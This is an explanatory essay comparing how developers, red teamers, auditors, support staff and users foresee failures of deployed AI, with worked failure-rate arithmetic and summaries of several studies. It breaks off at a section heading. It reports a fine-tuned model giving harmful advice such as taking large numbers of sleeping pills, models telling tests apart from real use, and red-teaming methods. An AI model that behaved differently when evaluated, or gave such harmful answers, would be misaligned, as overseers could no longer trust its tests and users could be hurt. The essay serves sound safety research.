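# Who best foresees the failures of deployed AI systems: developers, red teamers, auditors, support staff or users

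## What it means to foresee an AI failure, and why a person's position matters

An AI system fails when its behavior violates what its makers promised or what its users could reasonably expect. A chatbot may invent a refund policy, or a hospital tool may leave a drug allergy out of a patient summary. Five groups might foresee such failures. Developers build the system, red teamers attack it to find its weak points, auditors check it from outside against a standard or a claim, support staff answer complaints, and frontline users live or work with it every day. No study has scored all five groups on the same forecasts. Researchers have studied them separately, with quite different methods, so any comparison has to start from what each group can see and what would count as foresight.

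A flaw here means a condition or behaviour of a system that breaks a stated or implied expectation, whether or not it has hurt anyone. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared system for reporting AI flaws, uses the word in much the same broad sense. An incident is a real event in which an AI system contributed to harm or near harm. A flaw can be present in a released product for months before it causes an incident, and a warning is most useful during that time or earlier.

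### From training to daily use

A large language model, the kind of system behind most chatbots, is a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers adjust the weights by training the model on text and then on examples and ratings of good behaviour. Before release, they run the model through benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), give it to red teamers and sometimes let in outside auditors. The company then releases it to users or sells it to another company that builds it into a product. Complaints go to a support desk, and some of the feedback shapes the next version.

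Each group has its own vantage point, meaning what a person's role lets them see of the system's inputs, outputs, internals and consequences. An assistant that summarizes patient notes for hospital staff might occasionally leave out an allergy.

Developers can inspect the weights and the training data, and they usually hold the production traffic, the requests that real users send to the released system. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) conclude that the strongest evidence of how a model will behave in use comes from private production data, which only developers have. But developers cannot tell from a log of summaries that a patient nearly received penicillin. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) separate the first-order effects of an AI system, such as whether an output is accurate,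 from the second-order effects that follow when people act on that output. They argue that benchmarks measure the outputs and miss most of what people then do with them.

A red teamer chooses the inputs and sees the outputs, but often can't see the system's internals or ordinary traffic. Red teamers are rewarded for making the system fail, so they give little attention to everyday use. An auditor works through a list set by a standard, and a standard that covers privacy and bias may not cover an error such as a missing allergy. The company also largely decides how much access the auditor gets.

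Support staff see complaints from many hospitals at once, so they could in principle spot a pattern before anyone else. But they see only the problems that somebody noticed and reported, described by a person who may not know what went wrong. The nurse on the ward can see the note, the summary and the patient, and knows what a correct summary looks like, but she doesn't know whether other hospitals have the same problem. These are inferences from what the jobs involve, and there is little measurement to check them against, particularly for support staff.

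### Foresight, detection and diagnosis

Foresight means stating that a failure will happen, or how often, before it harms anyone in real use. Detection means noticing a failure that is already happening, and diagnosis means working out its cause. For example, a nurse who spots a missing allergy has detected a failure, and an engineer who then finds that the assistant cuts off very long notes has diagnosed it. Someone would have foreseen the failure if they had written before release that the tool would lose allergies that staff record at the end of long notes.

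Good evidence that different people have these abilities comes from factories in the early 1990s. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) examines two new machines that a computer manufacturer built for its own plants, one to inspect dots of solder paste on circuit boards and one to place components on the boards. Through interviews, the researchers collected 27 problems that appeared after installation, seemed serious enough to repair and had a known cause. Twenty-two of these surprised both users and developers, and factory staff were the first to notice all 22.

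One of those surprises was that the placing machine failed on light yellow boards. The machine found its position with a small camera, which had worked well in the laboratory on sample boards from the plant, all of which happened to be green. When it sometimes failed in the factory, development engineers travelled there and found that the camera could not pick out the metal pattern against a light yellow background. Factory staff knew that boards varied in colour, but they had not mentioned it because they did not know that anyone would care, and the developers had never thought to ask.

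The staff detected the problem and the engineers diagnosed it, but nobody foresaw it, even though one group already knew the decisive fact. Both groups often contributed to the diagnosis. *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) reports that work on 27 such failures moved between laboratory and plant about twice per problem on average, and as many as seven times. The factory study cannot show that developers are bad at foreseeing failures, because it included only problems observed in the field and left out any that engineers had already caught and fixed in the laboratory.

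### Four scores for a forecaster

Suppose that each group writes down its warnings before release and somebody checks them a year later. Coverage is the share of later failures that the group had named. Precision is the share of its warnings that proved right. With F for the set of failures that occurred and W for the set of failures the group warned of:

coverage = |F ∩ W| / |F|

precision = |F ∩ W| / |W|

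Lead time is the time between the warning and the first harm. A warning just before release does little good if the repair takes a month. Calibration is how close the predicted failure rates were to the real ones. A convenient measure, which Williams and colleagues use for their own forecasts, is the larger rate divided by the smaller. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a prediction of one failure in 5,000 conversations scores 2 if the true rate is one in 10,000.

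Predicting more failures tends to raise coverage but lower precision. Someone who predicts every conceivable mishap will have full coverage and very low precision, and someone who issues a single safe warning will have the reverse. Which matters more depends on how much effort it takes to check a false alarm and how much harm a missed failure causes. To catch a dropped allergy, most hospitals would presumably tolerate many false alarms.

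Failures are also harder to count than the fractions suggest. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, a mathematical study of software testing, point out that a "fault" in a program has no unique identity. Engineers tend to define it by whatever change made the failure go away, so two teams debugging the same program may list different faults. Similarly, "it drops allergies" and "it drops anything at the end of a long note" could be one AI failure or two, and a group that words its warnings broadly will seem to have better foresight than it has. For a fair comparison, the wording and the rule for matching a warning to a failure must be settled before anyone knows the result.

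### The arithmetic of rare failures

If a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, and one conversation does not affect another, then the chance that n conversations all pass without it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of meeting it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the hospital assistant leaves out an allergy once in every 10,000 ordinary conversations. A red team that holds 2,000 such conversations has about an 18% chance of seeing the failure at least once. A nurse who uses the assistant 500 times has about a 5% chance. Testers would need roughly 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance. If they see no failures in 2,000 conversations, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 670, at the usual 95% confidence level. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that typical test sets contain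 hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions every day.

A million user conversations would contain about 100 dropped allergies, but hardly any single user would meet the failure twice. Whether anyone else learns of it depends on reporting. If users report 1% of cases, one report arrives on average, and there is a 37% chance that none does. If one conversation in 200 draws a complaint of some kind, that single report arrives among about 5,000 others. The 1% rate is an assumption, but low reporting is plausible given that Longpre and colleagues found that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a report.

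The formula gives the chance that the failure happens in front of someone. The chance that the person notices it is lower, because an omission is hard to see. If an observer recognises a share s of the failures they meet, p in the formula becomes p × s. For example, if red teamers, who do not know the patients, would catch one dropped allergy in five and the nurse would catch nine in ten, the red team's chance over 2,000 conversations falls to about 4%. The nurse's chance over 500 conversations stays slightly above 4%, because knowing the patients makes up for seeing a quarter as many conversations.

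Deliberate search changes the result far more. Suppose a red teamer suspects that long notes trigger the failure, so they give the assistant only long notes, and this raises the failure rate 100-fold to one in 100. Then 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing the failure at least once, and 2,000 attempts would almost certainly produce it, with about 20 cases to study. Ordinary sampling would need 200,000 conversations to produce that many.

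Frankl and colleagues worked out when deliberate testing reduces failures more than tests that imitate ordinary use. Let q be the chance that an ordinary use triggers the failure and d the chance that a deliberate test does. If testers successfully repair the failure whenever it turns up, the expected failure rate after T tests is q(1 − d)^T for deliberate testing and q(1 − q)^T for tests that imitate ordinary use. Deliberate testing is therefore better exactly when d is greater than q. If the two kinds of test differ in cost, the better choice for rare failures is the one with the higher chance per test multiplied by the number of tests the budget will buy. In the hospital case, an expert attack would lose its advantage if it cost more than 100 times as much as checking an ordinary conversation.

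The value of d is high only where the tester's hunch about the system is right. For a failure that nobody thought to look for, d may be no higher than q, and it can be zero. A team that tests only short, tidy notes, for example, will never see this assistant omit an allergy, however long it tests. Frankl and colleagues add that a method good at finding failures may still leave a less reliable program than another method would, because testers can spend their effort on faults that rarely affect anyone in practice. Ordinary use, by contrast, finds the most common failures first, even if nobody thought to look for them.

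Averages hide a further reason why position matters. Different queries carry different risks, and Jones and colleagues accordingly write the chance of at least one failure as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

with a separate probability for each query. Suppose that the assistant fails only on long notes, that long notes make up 1% of all traffic, and that it fails on one in 100 of them. The overall rate is still one in 10,000. For a nurse on a ward where every note is long, though, 500 conversations now bring a 99% chance of meeting the failure. Her colleague in a clinic with short notes will never meet it and may sincerely tell the developers that the tool works. A survey of "users" would average the two.

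### What a successful attack leaves unknown

A red teamer who has found 20 dropped allergies knows that the failure exists and roughly how to trigger it, but not how often it will happen on the wards. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), automated red teaming finds extreme failures by shifting the inputs towards prompts that trigger them, and so gives up the estimate of frequency. Sampling from realistic inputs keeps the estimate but misses rare events. In the hospital case, the red team can find that the failure occurs in one long note out of 100, and the developer can see from its logs that long notes are 1% of traffic, but neither group can calculate the true rate alone.

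When a system is widely used, how much a flaw matters depends on how often it causes failures. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times when a billion people run AI agents continuously. They and others have begun to use importance sampling to estimate failure rates from deliberate searches. The researcher alters the model to make the failure, say, 100 times more likely, then counts each failure as a hundredth of one. In practice the correction varies between outputs, and the researcher can make it only by computing how likely each output was under both versions of the model. A human attacker can't make the same correction for a clever prompt, because the attacker doesn't have the equivalent probabilities.

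*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that its method needs about 500 samples to estimate a probability near one in 10,000, where plain sampling would need 10,000 tries to expect a single case. Yang and colleagues estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, though only on small models and for one fixed input at a time. Both methods require changing a model's internals, so developers can use them, but most outsiders can't unless the model's weights are published. Eshra and colleagues' method requires only sending prompts and reading answers, but it draws the prompts from an artificial distribution, and they warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

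All of this assumes the system behaves the same way in a test as it does on the ward. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. This evaluation awareness lowers p for anyone whose tests look like tests, but not for a nurse, whose requests don't look like tests.

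### Knowledge that is costly to move

Even if frontline users hold facts that developers lack, asking for them often disappoints. Von Hippel explains this by the "stickiness" of information, which he defines as the extra cost of transferring it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. Stickiness therefore depends on the receiver as well as the information, so a fact that a ward sister would grasp easily may be hard to explain to a software engineer who has never read a drug chart.

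Some knowledge is sticky because its owner cannot put it into words. Few swimmers know that they stay afloat partly by never quite emptying their lungs, and an experienced nurse may distrust a summary for reasons she could not list. Knowledge can also be sticky because there is so much of it, and for foresight this is probably the more important cause. Any single fact about the circuit-board plant, such as that some boards are yellow, would have been easy to send to the laboratory. But boards also vary in weight, size, stiffness and chemistry, and nobody could tell in advance which property would matter, because that depended on design choices the engineers had yet to make. Colour became relevant only once they chose a camera. To anticipate every field problem, they would have had to move almost the whole factory into the laboratory.

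The factory study also shows the limits of this explanation. For each of the 22 surprises, von Hippel and Tyre asked whether the information that would have prevented it existed while the machine was being designed. It did in 15 cases. The designers lacked the information in only five of those, and in the other ten they had it but failed to see what it implied. For example, they knew that the factory placed components on small mounds of solder paste, but they used adhesive tape in the laboratory because solder would have triggered the rules on hazardous materials. In the plant, components slid off the mounds. AI testers make a similar trade-off when they use clean synthetic notes because real ones raise privacy problems.

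The remaining seven surprises arose from information that did not exist until after installation. Users found new ways to work with the machines, and engineers elsewhere on the line thinned a plastic coating for their own reasons, which interfered with the inspection machine's laser. No interview before release could have revealed these changes. Similarly, if a hospital changes its note template six months after buying the assistant, the developers could not have learned of the change before release.

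By this count, asking users better questions would have directly helped with five of the 22 surprises. Two machines at one company are weak evidence for a general ratio, and people use a language model in far more varied settings than a circuit-board line. The pattern is still a reason to try an early version in a real setting rather than rely on questionnaires. Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, found that different settings offer different clues to a problem and different resources for solving it, which is why the engineers kept driving back to the plant. Even when users report problems, many organisations lack the skills to turn reviews and complaints into changes to an AI product, according to Schwartz and colleagues. A manager may also fail to pass a warning on.

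### Failures that never happened

A developer who foresees the dropped allergies and repairs the assistant before release has put that foresight to its best use, but leaves no failure for an incident database to record. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they evaluate prediction models. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond to the warning with fluids and hydrocortisone, which prevent the drop. Evaluators later find fewer cases of low blood pressure than the model predicted and conclude that it overestimates the risk. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* adds that a model that seems worse at telling high-risk from low-risk patients after its introduction may have helped those patients.

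The distortion can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose an AI product starts with 100 flaws, each of which would cause a failure in use. Developers name 80 of them and repair 70. Nurses in a pilot name 15 others, but nobody acts on their warnings. Thirty flaws reach the public: ten that developers named but didn't repair, 15 that nurses named, and five that neither group saw. An investigator who works back from the failures will credit developers with coverage of 33% and nurses with 50%, when the true figures are 80% and 15%. Precision is distorted even more, because only ten of the developers' 80 warnings will appear to have come true, compared with all 15 of the nurses'.

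Measured lead time is biased in the same way, because early warnings leave time for a repair and so drop out of the record, while late ones stay in it. Comparisons that start from failures in the field therefore tend to overrate groups whose warnings were ignored and underrate groups with the power to act on their own warnings. The bias also affects careers, since companies reward people who handle crises over those who prevent them, according to The Systems Thinker's *Superstitious Learning*. The title of Repenning and Sterman's (2001) paper on process improvement, *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, comes from an interviewee's complaint.

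Developers can partly measure how many failures a repair prevented by keeping the unrepaired model and replaying recorded conversations through it. A hospital can't do the equivalent, which would be to rerun last year's patients without treatment. Williams and colleagues already replay old conversations through new models to forecast how they will behave, and replaying newer conversations through an old model should also work. The developer would also need a dated list of warnings and what it did about each. Only the developer has the old model, the conversations and the list, so outsiders can properly credit developers for foresight only if developers publish this evidence.

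## Experiments on who predicts and who finds a model's errors

In a laboratory, researchers can choose the questions in advance, ask people where a model will go wrong and count how often they were right. Nobody repairs the model between the forecast and the result, so a correct forecast doesn't prevent the failure that would confirm it. However, the failures in these experiments are mostly wrong answers to exam questions, and the forecasters are mostly members of the public recruited online. Developers, auditors and support staff hardly take part.

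### How people generalise from one answer to the next

People often try a chatbot on a few questions and guess how it will do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such guesses. Respondents first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles, and the researchers did not name the model.

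Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's beliefs, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to pick out pairs that would. BERT became fairly good at this, which means people generalise in regular ways. For instance, they react more to failure than to success. BERT's predicted chance of a changed belief averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. A developer could in principle use such a model to foresee where customers will trust a product too much, even if the customers can't foresee it themselves.

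These guesses matter because they decide what people use a model for. In the paper's notation, f is the model, x is a question, t is 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and h is the share of a person's questions that are x. Performance in use is then

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

The share h depends on the model, because people ask a model what they believe it can answer. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is better on any fixed test. But if its user concludes that it can do all mathematics and asks the three kinds of question equally often, a third of the answers will be wrong. The first model's user, who asks only for arithmetic, will get no wrong answers.

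To see whether real models cause this trouble, the researchers had eight of them answer sampled questions, with BERT standing in for the human respondents. If b is the person's belief that an answer will be correct, y is 1 when it is and 0 when it isn't, and α is the extra weight on wrong answers, the score is

average of [y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)] ÷ average of [y + α(1 − y)]

Someone who uses the model whenever they are more than 50% confident has an α of 1, and someone who requires 99% confidence has an α of 99. GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at an α of 1 (0.569) and worst at an α of 99 (0.379). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

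The reversal is small. At the 99% threshold all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on 500 sampled pairs of questions, so little should rest on their exact order. It seems more reliable that all eight scores fall below 0.5, which is what answering "50%" to every question would earn at any threshold. With α at 99, the score is close to the average doubt that people would have felt about the questions the model got wrong, the errors that matter most to a cautious user. People would therefore have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of being right on those questions, and the much weaker Alpaca about 61%.

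In one real misjudgment, people saw Llama-2, a model from Meta, correctly track which players had swapped positions in a football match. This made them more confident that it would solve a second puzzle with almost the same wording, but it got that one wrong.

### Errors in places that look safe

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) studied that kind of surprise on a much larger scale in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, gathering about 4.2 million answers from 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. The researchers also surveyed people about how hard such questions were, and used the replies to score every question from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail it.

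Models generally did worse on questions that people thought were hard, so even a non-expert can partly foresee the errors of a model they have never examined. But people could not find questions easy enough for the models to answer reliably. No model in the LLaMA family reached 60% correct on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy tasks. A user who has watched a model add 50-digit numbers will reasonably trust it with "Add 3913 and 92", but the paper gives this as the type of simple request that models still made errors on.

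The early models often produced something that was plainly not an answer, which was a useful warning. Training models to follow instructions and please human raters made this far less common, and the trained models gave plausible wrong answers instead. They also did not reliably decline more often as the questions got harder.

In a second survey, participants saw the models' outputs and judged whether they were correct. They often accepted wrong answers, even to questions they could recognise as hard. The exceptions were easy additions and many of the anagrams, which take little effort to check because anyone can see whether the letters of a proposed word match. This survey tested whether people could detect errors rather than predict them, and detection seems to depend less on who is looking than on how easily they can check. However, most of the participants were non-experts, and a chemist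 would presumably have caught more of the errors in chemistry.

### What the internals are worth

Developers can see how much probability a model assigned to its answer, which users normally can't. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this probability with human judgment. Their 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

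The researchers used a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a judge had more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 59% and 60%, while the models' own probabilities scored much higher, between 75% and 78%. This is one of the few direct measurements of what a view of the internals adds.

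However, this experiment compared participants with the model's confidence, not with a developer, and someone at the company still has to look at that confidence and act on it. The researchers also chose questions spread across the model's whole range of confidence, which probably made it look more informative than it is on everyday requests. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge. When they overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time. A pharmacist checking a dose might well spot errors better than the model's probability does, but the experiment did not test this.

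Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at judging whether the model was right. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of how sure the model was. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the trials in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, both overconfidence and the gap in AUC shrank. Some of users' failure to notice errors therefore comes from the text the company shows them.

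All of these error rates are out of date. The newest model in the three studies is a small version of GPT-4o, and there is little follow-up evidence. Zhou and colleagues later posted dozens of examples of the same problems in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models, but they call the examples anecdotal.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had 28 participants predict how GPT-4, by then an old model, would answer altered versions of a question, before and after they read its explanations. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. On questions that reversed an assumption in the original, they were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-or-no answers.

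The findings about people seem more likely to last than the findings about models. Newer models may no longer get short sums wrong, but people have had no comparable reason to stop trusting long, fluent explanations. Rarer errors would also give users less practice at spotting them. This remains a guess until someone repeats the experiments on current models.

### A result that specialists did not expect

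A survey of researchers by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues, done before they published *Emergent Misalignment* in 2025, provided a test of whether specialists predict a model's errors better than the public does. The team had fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further, on a narrow set of 6,000 examples. In each one, an assistant gave a user computer code with a security hole and did not mention the hole.

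The resulting model behaved badly on topics far from programming. When asked to choose dinner guests from history, it sometimes picked leading Nazis, and it told some users who said they were bored to take large numbers of sleeping pills. It gave such answers about 6% of the time on questions the team had fixed in advance, and 20% of the time on a selection of questions that brought out the effect. The original GPT-4o almost never did so.

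Before releasing the paper, the team showed researchers who didn't know the results a long list of possible experimental outcomes, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. According to Evans's account, quoted in the commentary *On Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers rated the real results "highly surprising", especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Because the survey came before the release, Evans could cite these ratings when many people later called the result obvious. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a later study of the same effect, treats the survey as a sign of an alarming gap in researchers' understanding.

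The survey is weaker evidence about specialists in general. The researchers rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities, so we can't tell whether they were well calibrated. We also need to know how they rated the invented outcomes on the list, because we learn little from their ratings if they found everything surprising. Most importantly, the team ran the survey because they had a strange result. A fair score for specialists would also have to include experiments that came out as expected, which researchers rarely poll colleagues about.

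The team hadn't foreseen the effect. Evans told the podcast AXRP (2025) that they found it more or less by accident while testing whether models can describe their own habits. A model trained on insecure code rated its own alignment with human values as low. Betley wondered whether the rating was accurate and began asking the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, said he would not have thought to test for this.

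The people who had chosen the training data and could question the model at will were the best placed to foresee the failure, but they didn't predict it. They detected it quickly because their access let them follow up an odd answer the same day. A red teamer working from a list of known dangers would have had little reason to ask a coding model about dinner parties.

Within about 18 months of being surprised by the effect, researchers understood it well enough to start forecasting it. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tries to predict misbehaviour from the training data alone. The forecaster rates a dataset from 0 to 100 on features that earlier research had linked to the problem, such as whether the data rewards a coherent bad character or merely contains isolated mistakes. Specialists may be much better at foreseeing a repeat of a failure than its first occurrence, which is still valuable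 if many companies are about to repeat it.

### Forecasts of progress by group

Several groups have forecast the same AI questions, but those questions were about how capable AI would become, not how it would fail. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of these forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it.

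Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had forecast a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

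Forecasts for 2025 alone look better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The clear miss was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where forecasts were 20 percentage points too low. This is worrying because a model that can hack better than expected can also do unexpected damage.

Todd's scores are not good grounds for concluding that the people nearest to the technology foresee the most, or that the same order would hold for failures. The outcomes Todd scored all moved together in one fast period, so a group that habitually expects rapid progress would have scored well whether or not it knew more. Forecasters of progress are also given a specific question, such as what the score on a benchmark will be, while somebody forecasting failures has to think of the failure first, as the emergent misalignment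 survey shows. Chief executives also have a strong incentive to predict very capable models in public, and very little incentive to predict failures such as a model inventing a refund policy.

### One set of applications, three kinds of testers

The closest thing to a direct comparison of who finds errors is a pilot that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) reported on in November 2025. The pilot, part of a programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), tested chatbot applications with scripted prompts, attacks by red teamers and sessions with ordinary field testers.

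Each of the three tasks was a harmless substitute for a more serious risk. A television assistant had to discuss a series without giving away the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information. A meal planner had to respect people's diets, and a travel planner had to avoid stating falsehoods with confidence. NIST told the red teamers to "break" each application's rules. It told field testers to imagine they wanted a meal or a trip and to chat until they had what they needed.

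Seven annotators then labelled 508 of the conversations, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into scores from 0 to 10, where higher means more risk. For both human groups, the score is the average of the annotators' labels and the testers' own ratings. The report gives these results for three example applications:

| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teamers | Field testers | Field tests: annotators' labels | Field tests: testers' own ratings |
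|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| B, television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| C, meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

Each kind of testing produces the highest score once. For the meal planner, the scripted prompts exposed the most trouble, and the script partly explains this. Its only eight prompts included requests for July 4th hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, then for someone with nut allergies, then "the more raw, the better", then for a patient with coeliac disease, and then asked why there was no cheese. The television script had three prompts, two of them simple questions about characters' love interests. The order might have changed if NIST's staff had written an easier meal script and a harder television one.

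The television application was the only one that field testers judged more harshly than the annotators did. In their individual answers, the testers rated helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction at 5.00, the middle of the scale, but the risk score for revealing spoilers was 0.00. They seem to have been disappointed by the assistant for reasons other than spoilers. NIST also counts withholding permitted information as a breach of the rules, but the task wasn't designed to catch that failure.

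Field testers rated the other two applications higher than the annotators did, by 1.39 points for the travel planner and 1.53 for the meal planner. This doesn't clearly show that ordinary users overlook problems that trained readers notice, because much of the gap arises from the testers also rating qualities such as helpfulness, which can be high even when an answer is wrong. The gap was smaller for specific errors. When asked directly whether the meal planner had gone against their diet or preferences, field testers gave answers that scored 3.33, while the annotators' score for broken rules in the same sessions was 2.50. For false travel information, the testers' score was 3.33 and the annotators' was 3.42.

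*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) also gives reason to be wary of general ratings, because it finds that users' evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. A tester who expects little may rate a poor meal plan highly. Asking about a specific failure, such as a forbidden ingredient, should reduce this effect, though nobody has shown that it eliminates it.

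When annotators judged whether an application had broken its rules, the red teamers' sessions scored higher than the field testers' for all three applications (3.87 against 3.42, 5.40 against 3.26, and 4.24 against 2.50). This is to be expected, since the red teamers were told to try to break the applications. The scores don't show which of those breaches would occur in normal use. Even trained annotators found it hard to judge whether a rule had been broken, and in an initial round they chose "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 judgments.

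NIST warns that scores for different applications can't be compared, because each application had a different task. That leaves three separate comparisons between the groups. If the three kinds of testing were equally good and luck alone decided each comparison, one of them would still come first in all three a ninth of the time, so even that result would have been weak evidence. The pilot was meant to test a way of measuring and did not follow the applications into real use, so it could not show whose findings came true. A proper ranking would need dozens of applications, equal hours for each group, the same measure throughout and enough follow-up to see which problems reached the public.

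### Paying people to find confident mistakes

If instructions and incentives matter so much, they should be able to help ordinary people find failures that other methods miss. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015) used them this way in *Beat the Machine*, an experiment that predates modern chatbots. Advertisers used software to classify web pages so that they could keep their adverts off pages with hate speech or adult content. The researchers paid online workers to submit pages that the software would misclassify, and the reward increased with the software's confidence in its wrong answer.

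The workers found more errors than the standard methods of sampling and checking pages, and many more of the errors that the software made with high confidence. The errors they found were often related and revealed whole topics that the software had failed to learn.

In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, a model's own probabilities were a better guide to its errors than people were. But a developer who relies on those probabilities will inspect the cases where the model's confidence is low and miss the errors it makes with high confidence. Paid outsiders don't see the probabilities, so they aren't misled by them. They submit pages they expect to cause errors, and each submission is a small forecast that is immediately scored. This isn't quite foresight about a released product, since workers can drop a bad idea and try another, but it shows that people who can't see a model's internals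 can outperform a check that depends on them.

The result is also consistent with deliberate search, because the reward gave workers a reason to look for rare and confident errors in particular. A flat fee for each mistake would have paid them as much for errors on borderline pages, which the developers would probably have found anyway.

### Turning users' reports into something developers can use

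In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) asked end users to describe how or why a model had failed, because a failing example doesn't show what is wrong with the system. They built a tool called Deblinder, which lets developers group similar descriptions and then gather more examples to check whether a suspected pattern is real. In trials with ten AI practitioners, the participants used the reports to identify kinds of input on which the model did badly. The researchers then collected more data of those kinds and used it to improve the model.

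Users and developers divide the work much as people did in the circuit-board factory, where staff noticed the problems and engineers traced the causes. Users' explanations are guesses, and some will be wrong. Developers must test them, which requires the model and a supply of further examples that users don't have. Organisers of a flaw-reporting event at the DEF CON hacking conference likewise wanted more than a bad output from participants.

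WeAudit, a system by Deng and colleagues (2025), guides people through looking for harmful outputs from generative AI, comparing what they find and reporting it to the company. The researchers evaluated it with 45 users over three weeks and interviewed ten generative AI practitioners. Users could draw on their own lives to recognise harms, and the system helped them describe those harms in a way that practitioners could act on.

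Neither study gave a matched group of developers the same time with the same model, so neither shows that users found things developers would have missed. The practitioners judged whether the reports looked useful, and a report can look useful to an engineer even if the failure it describes is rare. The studies support the more modest claim that users who get some structure and a receptive audience can contribute more than thumbs-down ratings would suggest.

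### Failures that need no attacker

Red teamers can also try to take the user's position. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes a team that does so routinely. When planning a test, the team specifies who is using the system, whether a scammer or a typical customer who means no harm.

In one case they gave an image generator prompts about a secretary and a boss without stating anyone's gender, and looked at whom it drew in each role. In another they examined how a chatbot answered a user in distress. Neither failure takes technical skill or bad intentions to trigger, and a team that thought only about attackers could miss both, because an attacker has no interest in, for example, getting a stereotyped picture of an office.

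The Microsoft team also argues that people remain essential to red teaming, partly because only a specialist can judge some outputs. A red teamer can ask for medical advice as easily as a patient can, but may not know that the reply is dangerous. Someone who knows the language and culture of the intended users may spot an offensive answer that an English-speaking tester would accept. Because testers can trigger a failure without recognising it, the team brings in people with the knowledge to recognise it.

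The account is a company's description of its own work, with case studies chosen to illustrate lessons. It doesn't report how many failures the team missed, or how many of its findings would have harmed customers. It does make the division between red teamers and users look less sharp, since a good red teamer spends part of the day imitating ordinary users. But red teamers can only imitate users they have thought of. They could easily paste a very long patient note into the hospital assistant, but they might not think to until somebody mentions that nurses write such notes.

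## Forecasts of model misbehaviour checked against real use

Red teamers who imitate ordinary users have to imagine what those users would say. A company with a released chatbot already has real conversations and can feed the openings of those conversations to its next model. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used this method, which they call deployment simulation, to forecast how often new models in the GPT-5 series would misbehave. They then counted how often the models did so in real use.

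### Replaying old conversations with a new model

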